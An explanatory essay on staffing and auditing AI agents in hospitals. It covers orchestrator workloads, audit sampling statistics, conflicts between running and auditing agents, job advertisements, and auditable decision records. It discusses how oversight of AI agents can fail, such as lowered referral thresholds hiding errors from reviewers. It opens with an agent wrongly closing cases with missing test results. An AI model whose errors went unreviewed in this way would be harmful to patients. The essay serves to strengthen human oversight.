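One Thursday the laboratory renames its potassium test. The agent no longer recognises the results, so it treats them as missing, marks the cases normal and closes them. By ten o'clock it has referred two cases instead of the usual twenty. The orchestrator notices the drop, opens some of the closed cases and finds the mistake. She pauses the agent, hands its queue to other nurses and reopens the morning's cases.

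The auditor then finds out whether the agent missed other renamed tests, whether any patient went home with dangerously high potassium, and why nobody had tested what the agent does when a result is missing. He also has to ask whether the orchestrator should have noticed an hour earlier. He reports to the hospital's patient-safety committee, which can order changes the orchestrator might not want.

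The auditor can also test the people who review referrals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends planting known errors among the cases awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. The auditor should plant them, since an orchestrator who knows which cases are fake can't be tested on them. The hospital also has to ensure that a planted error can't reach a patient if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 errors, their true detection rate could be between about 46% and 88%, so the auditor needs to repeat the test before drawing firm conclusions.

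### How many referrals can one person review?

If the agents refer 5% of their 2,000 daily actions and each referral takes four minutes, the orchestrator's review time is

2,000 × 0.05 × 4 = 400 minutes

That is six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves little time in an eight-hour shift for breaks or for a problem like Thursday's. If the agents refer 10%, she has 200 cases to review, which would take 800 minutes. She could review 120 of them in eight hours without a break, and the other 80 would wait until the next day, when 200 more would arrive. After five days the backlog would be 400 cases.

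Four minutes is an assumption, and real times depend on the case. In Bao and colleagues' study of Decision2Care, intensive-care clinicians took a median of 3.4 minutes to predict whether a patient would die and another 1.2 minutes to review the agent's prediction. Those clinicians had just studied the patient's records to make their own prediction, so somebody opening the case for the first time would need longer than 1.2 minutes to review it properly.

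*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the work exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It should also track how long cases wait and how long reviewers spend on each. A reviewer who suddenly approves twice as many cases an hour may have become more efficient or may have stopped reading them.

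Hiring more reviewers may not keep up with the growth in agents' work for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on supervising AI output, argues that hiring increases review capacity linearly at best, while the amount to review can grow at a compound rate. More accurate agents don't necessarily solve this. If a hospital's agents go from 2,000 actions a day with a 2% error rate to 6,000 with a 1% error rate, daily errors rise from 40 to 60.

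The argument fits hospitals imperfectly, because it concerns settings where anyone can submit AI output for review, whereas a hospital can refuse to switch on another agent. Still, some hospitals already find their current number hard to manage. Inova Health, a health system in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds at least 12 a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, said the volume had begun to "outpace our ability to deal with it by hand". He was talking about evaluating and monitoring tools, which is mostly auditing work.

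### Why one person shouldn't do both jobs

An orchestrator with 800 minutes of referrals has an easy way to halve them, which is to let the agents refer less. *READY or Not* (2026), which includes a case study of clinical auditing, shows how to calculate what this does to reliability. The agent finishes a case and produces a signal, such as a confidence score. The hospital accepts the result if the signal reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. Let *k* be the share of cases it accepts, *g* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of referred cases that reviewers resolve correctly. Then

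reliability = *k* × *g* + (1 − *k*) × *h*

Suppose the hospital accepts the model's answer in 90% of cases, 97% of those answers are right, and reviewers resolve 95% of the remaining cases correctly. Overall reliability is 96.8%. The orchestrator then lowers the threshold so that the hospital accepts the model's answer in 95% of cases. The newly accepted cases are harder, so only 96% of accepted answers are now right, and reliability falls to about 96.0%. Her workload drops from 800 minutes to 400, but the hospital makes about 17 more errors a day.

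An orchestrator who set a threshold that sends fewer cases to human review would notice the saved time immediately, but she would find the extra errors only if she looked for them, because they are in cases that nobody reviewed. If she also chose which cases to audit, she could miss those errors without being dishonest, because she would naturally look for the problems she had in mind when she set the threshold.

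Some real jobs contain this conflict. Virtual Vocations' *Senior Manager, Clinical Operations* (2026) advertises a job designing how cases pass from AI to clinicians, setting up quality oversight and tracking "automation coverage", which presumably means the share of work that AI handles. If the company rewards high coverage, the manager has a reason to send fewer cases to clinicians. OnMed's *AI Operations Lead* runs agents for business tasks rather than patient care. The lead is responsible for the agents' accuracy and also defines what counts as "correct".

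A small clinic may not be able to pay both an orchestrator and a separate auditor, since the auditor needs to understand the agents nearly as well as the orchestrator does. It could share an auditor with other clinics, or ask a clinician from another practice to review a sample of cases every month. The auditor and the orchestrator can know each other, but the orchestrator shouldn't choose which cases the auditor reviews, edit the auditor's report or decide whether the auditor keeps the job.

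### The forecast and the vacancies

McKinsey's *Reimagining life science enterprises with agentic AI* predicts that drug and medical-device companies could need agent orchestrators, managers of AI governance and agent quality, and agent supervisors. McKinsey analysed 270 workflows and 1,200 tasks to estimate what agents might do, but this doesn't show whom companies have hired. As a consultancy, it also has a commercial interest in companies reorganising around AI. It expects up to 95% of life-science roles to have "agentic teammates", and two-thirds of those roles to involve building, managing or supervising simpler agents. If so, orchestration may more often become a small part of many people's jobs than a separate profession.

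Job vacancies have less consistent titles. The closest laboratory example is *AI for Quantum Operations Lead* (2026), which the quantum-computer company QuEra Computing posted in June. The lead decides where AI may help calibrate the machines, diagnose faults and recommend repairs. AI can make recommendations or adjust settings within constraints, while deterministic software enforces hardware limits and handles safety. The company wants someone who has led work in AI, robotics, scientific instruments or similar fields and can design the boundary between the AI and the deterministic software. This is an orchestrator's job at the planning level, but it includes some of the auditor's work, because the company will judge the lead partly on how well the models are validated, as well as on faster calibration and recovery.

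In hospitals, West London NHS Trust's *Clinical Safety Officer and AI Lead* combines the jobs more completely, leading the deployment of AI across the trust and auditing the tools once they are in use. The post was advertised in February 2026 at £82,906 to £94,632 a year. UAB Medicine, in Alabama, advertises one post to carry out its AI governance and keep AI projects running. UCSF Health's *AI Oversight and Policy Lead* manages the work of the AI oversight committee and supports the deployment of AI.

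Mount Sinai, in New York, separates the work better. According to TechTarget, the health system has more than 100 live uses of AI and an independent assurance laboratory, which tests higher-risk tools before deployment and monitors them afterwards. The laboratory makes recommendations to a separate governance team. According to a job advert on the American Society of Nuclear Cardiology's careers site, such a laboratory checks whether results are reproducible, compares performance between groups of patients, and tests how a system performs on unusual cases or on data unlike its training data.

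Job advertisements don't show whether employers filled the roles, but Diaz (2026), in *Health systems add IT leadership roles*, reports new executive appointments made partly to strengthen AI governance. HealthLeaders reports that about one in four health systems or large hospitals has a chief AI officer or equivalent. It also reports that candidates are scarce because technology companies pay more, so some hospitals train their own staff or buy the expertise from vendors. Buying expertise for auditing is risky if the same vendor supplies the agents.

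Other surveys measure governance rather than jobs. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that 70% of health-system finance leaders surveyed in 2025 said they had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% a year earlier. Hospitals with a process may still lack the staff time to run it. In Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its technology, quality and safety budgets on overseeing AI. Only 22% of the leaders were highly confident that they could give a regulator or insurer a complete explanation of an AI decision within 30 days. None of these surveys counts the people who run or audit agents, so they don't show how common the two jobs are.

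### Training, authority and standing

West London requires a registered nurse, social worker or allied health professional (such as a physiotherapist) who is also accredited as a clinical safety officer, a recognised role in NHS digital safety. Experience with AI is desirable but not required. Mayo Clinic's *Director*, an advertisement for the head of its AI governance operations, lists a degree and ten years' experience in healthcare, technology or a related field as qualifications, but no clinical licence. West London's hire may therefore need colleagues who know how to test a model, while Mayo's may need colleagues who can recognise when a plausible recommendation is dangerous.

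The Mayo director earns $204,256 to $306,384 a year and must both speed up the deployment of clinical AI and be willing to say "no" or "not yet" to tools that fall short. The director has real authority, but may be reluctant to use it if success in the job depends on quick deployment. Commure sells agents for healthcare administration, and its *AI Agents Operations Associate* (2026) pays $20 to $25 an hour. The associate may also have authority, but a junior employee may find it harder to stop a system that her employer's customers depend on.

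None of these advertisements requires a professional licence specifically for running or auditing AI agents. A nurse who approves an unsafe agent could lose her registration, because her profession has rules and a regulator, while a manager without a clinical licence who made the same mistake in the same post could lose the job but take a similar one elsewhere.

### What a clean audit allows

Suppose the auditor checks 250 randomly chosen completed actions and finds no errors. If the agents' true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so at 95% confidence the audit rules out only higher rates. The hospital's next 100,000 actions, or 50 days' work, could still contain about 1,200 errors. The same arithmetic would apply if Utah's physicians found nothing wrong with the renewals for the first 250 patients.

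The true rate may be far lower, but the auditor can't know that from this sample. To lower the limit to 0.1%, he would need about 3,000 clean cases. At four minutes each, they would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

This assumes that the auditor notices every error. If he catches only 70% of them, 250 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%. The sample may also contain very few of the most dangerous actions. If 2% of the actions involve blood thinners, he will see about five of them, and five clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. He should therefore take a separate, larger sample of the dangerous actions, even if that means checking fewer appointment reminders.

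### Random cases and disputed cases

Auditors often start with cases in which somebody disagreed with the agent, because they are likely to contain errors. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists question 400 of the agents' 10,000 prescription renewals:

| | Renewals | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist questioned it | 400 | 100 |
| Pharmacist did not | 9,600 | 100 |
| **All renewals** | **10,000** | **200** |

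If the auditor examines 250 disputed renewals, he will find about 62 errors, enough to see patterns and learn when pharmacists are right. But he can't conclude that the agents are wrong a quarter of the time, since their overall error rate is 2%. He will also see none of the 100 errors that pharmacists missed. A random sample of 250 would give a fair estimate of how common errors are. But it would contain only about five, too few to learn much about their causes.

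*From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an audit of disputed cases involving an agent that read measurements patients sent from home and judged how urgent they were. In 17 cases, the agent rated the problem at least two levels more serious than most of the human reviewers had. Two other physicians judged these cases independently, and one sided with the agent in 15 and the other in 16. This is good evidence that the agent's most extreme warnings were usually reasonable. The sample contains only cases that the agent rated as more serious than most reviewers did, so it can't show how often the agent missed an emergency or how often the agent and the reviewers made the same mistake.

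Models and clinicians may often make the same mistakes. Bao and colleagues gave three intensive-care clinicians 72 cases, including 33 in which Decision2Care had wrongly predicted whether the patient would die within 90 days. In 20 of the 33, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too. An auditor who reviewed only the cases where Decision2Care disagreed with most of the clinicians would have missed those 20.

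The researchers had deliberately included more wrong predictions than usual (46% of the cases, compared with 26% in the full groups), then weighted the results to estimate the agent's normal performance. A hospital can do the same if it records how likely each case was to be sampled. The auditor could then examine many disputed or dangerous cases without overstating the overall error rate, as long as the sample also includes some ordinary cases.

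### What a reviewable record holds

The auditor also has to work out why an agent made a mistake, and can't rely on its written explanation. The November 2026 paper by Bao and colleagues proposes recording decisions in a form that an auditor can test. Decision2Care produces probabilities for the answers to fixed questions, such as which action to take next or whether to order a particular blood test. Ordinary software then applies a rule, such as ordering the test if the probability is at least 0.5.

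The record of each decision contains the question, the patient information available at the time, the probability of each option, the rule, the action and the result. An auditor can restore that patient information and ask the question again.

One patient had upper abdominal pain shortly after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The correct diagnosis was a clot in the lung. From the patient's history alone, the model gave a clot a probability of 0.05 and an inflamed gallbladder 0.89, even though the gallbladder was gone. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. An auditor who saw only the final diagnosis would have no reason to investigate. A record of the earlier probabilities would let the auditor see that the model had overlooked the operation and might make the same mistake in a patient who never gets a chest scan.

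He can also remove a result and run the case again. The team traced four confident errors to imaging reports, and removing the report produced the right diagnosis in three of them. In 37 pancreatitis cases, removing two blood tests that doctors use to diagnose the disease lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source made no difference. Rerunning cases this way gives much better evidence of what the agent relied on than its own explanation would.

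Drug orders leave the same kind of record. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose a combination that included a related drug. Its allergy check flagged that drug, then flagged another in the second combination, and the third combination passed. If the patient reacted badly anyway, the auditor could tell whether the allergy was missing from the patient's chart or the check had failed.

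Keeping the record may reduce accuracy. On the same admissions, Decision2Care scored 86.5%, while agents built on three different language models scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. More than half of the gap between Decision2Care and the two better agents came from a single disease, cholecystitis. Another decision model did better on that disease, so the gap may not be permanent. Decision2Care was more than 40 times as fast as the agents, which makes it practical to run a case repeatedly during an audit.

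Decision2Care referred half of its cases to people, and those cases included 67 of its 71 errors, which left only four in the cases it kept. The orchestrator would need more than eight full-time reviewers if her agents referred half of their 2,000 actions.

The clinicians who reviewed the agent's mortality predictions judged that it had read every essential record in 91% of reviews, and rated the prediction as at least defensible in 84%. But 46% of the 90-day predictions in those cases were wrong, so at least 65 of the 216 reviews must have rated the prediction defensible or better in a case where the 90-day prediction was wrong. Some deaths are hard to foresee, so the reviewers weren't necessarily at fault. But an auditor who asks only whether a decision was defensible will pass many that turn out to be wrong.

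Nobody has yet tested whether the new kind of record helps auditors find more errors or helps clinicians make better decisions. The model can choose only from the options it receives, so the auditor needs to check whether the right one was among them. The model doesn't always give exactly the same answer to the same question, and a later version could answer differently. The hospital should therefore keep the version that made the decision, or make sure that its vendor does.

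### More accountability, or another person to blame?

A good record and a separate auditor can help a hospital assign accountability more precisely. After the potassium incident, the laboratory could be held accountable for changing the test's name without warning, the orchestrator for how quickly she reacted, and the hospital for approving an agent that treated missing results as normal. Each would be accountable for something they knew about and could have changed, much as the AMA's October framework recommends.

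These jobs can also make someone answerable for decisions she can't properly check. Suppose the hospital gives an orchestrator 800 minutes of referrals in one shift and doesn't let her pause the agents. If she misses a dangerous result, her name is on the approval, and managers can say that a trained person was in charge. This makes her the "liability sponge" that doctors feared becoming. Her employer would normally pay the compensation, but she could still lose her job and perhaps her nursing registration.

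*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a US surgeons' society, recommends a chief health AI officer to vet tools, monitor them and withdraw those that perform badly. It also recommends that hospitals check how clinicians use AI at the bedside, much as hospital pharmacists check how doctors use drugs. According to the paper, these measures may not settle who is liable after a patient is harmed, but they are important for preventing harm. The comparison with pharmacists is useful because they can question a prescription before the patient takes the drug, and their profession expects them to. An AI officer and her staff need similar power.

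Outside review could help when an auditor's managers ignore him. In late July 2026, New Jersey's Hackensack Meridian Health became the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's certification for responsible use of AI, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. The Joint Commission accredits most US health systems, so hospitals have reason to take it seriously. The certification covers governance, safeguards, monitoring and training, and requires voluntary reporting of safety events. It can confirm that a hospital has an auditor and a way to report problems, but it doesn't replace the auditor's checks on individual decisions.

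A hospital can see how these jobs work in practice by reviewing what happened the last time the orchestrator paused an agent or the auditor reported a fault. A manager who restarted the agent without fixing the problem should have to sign for that decision.
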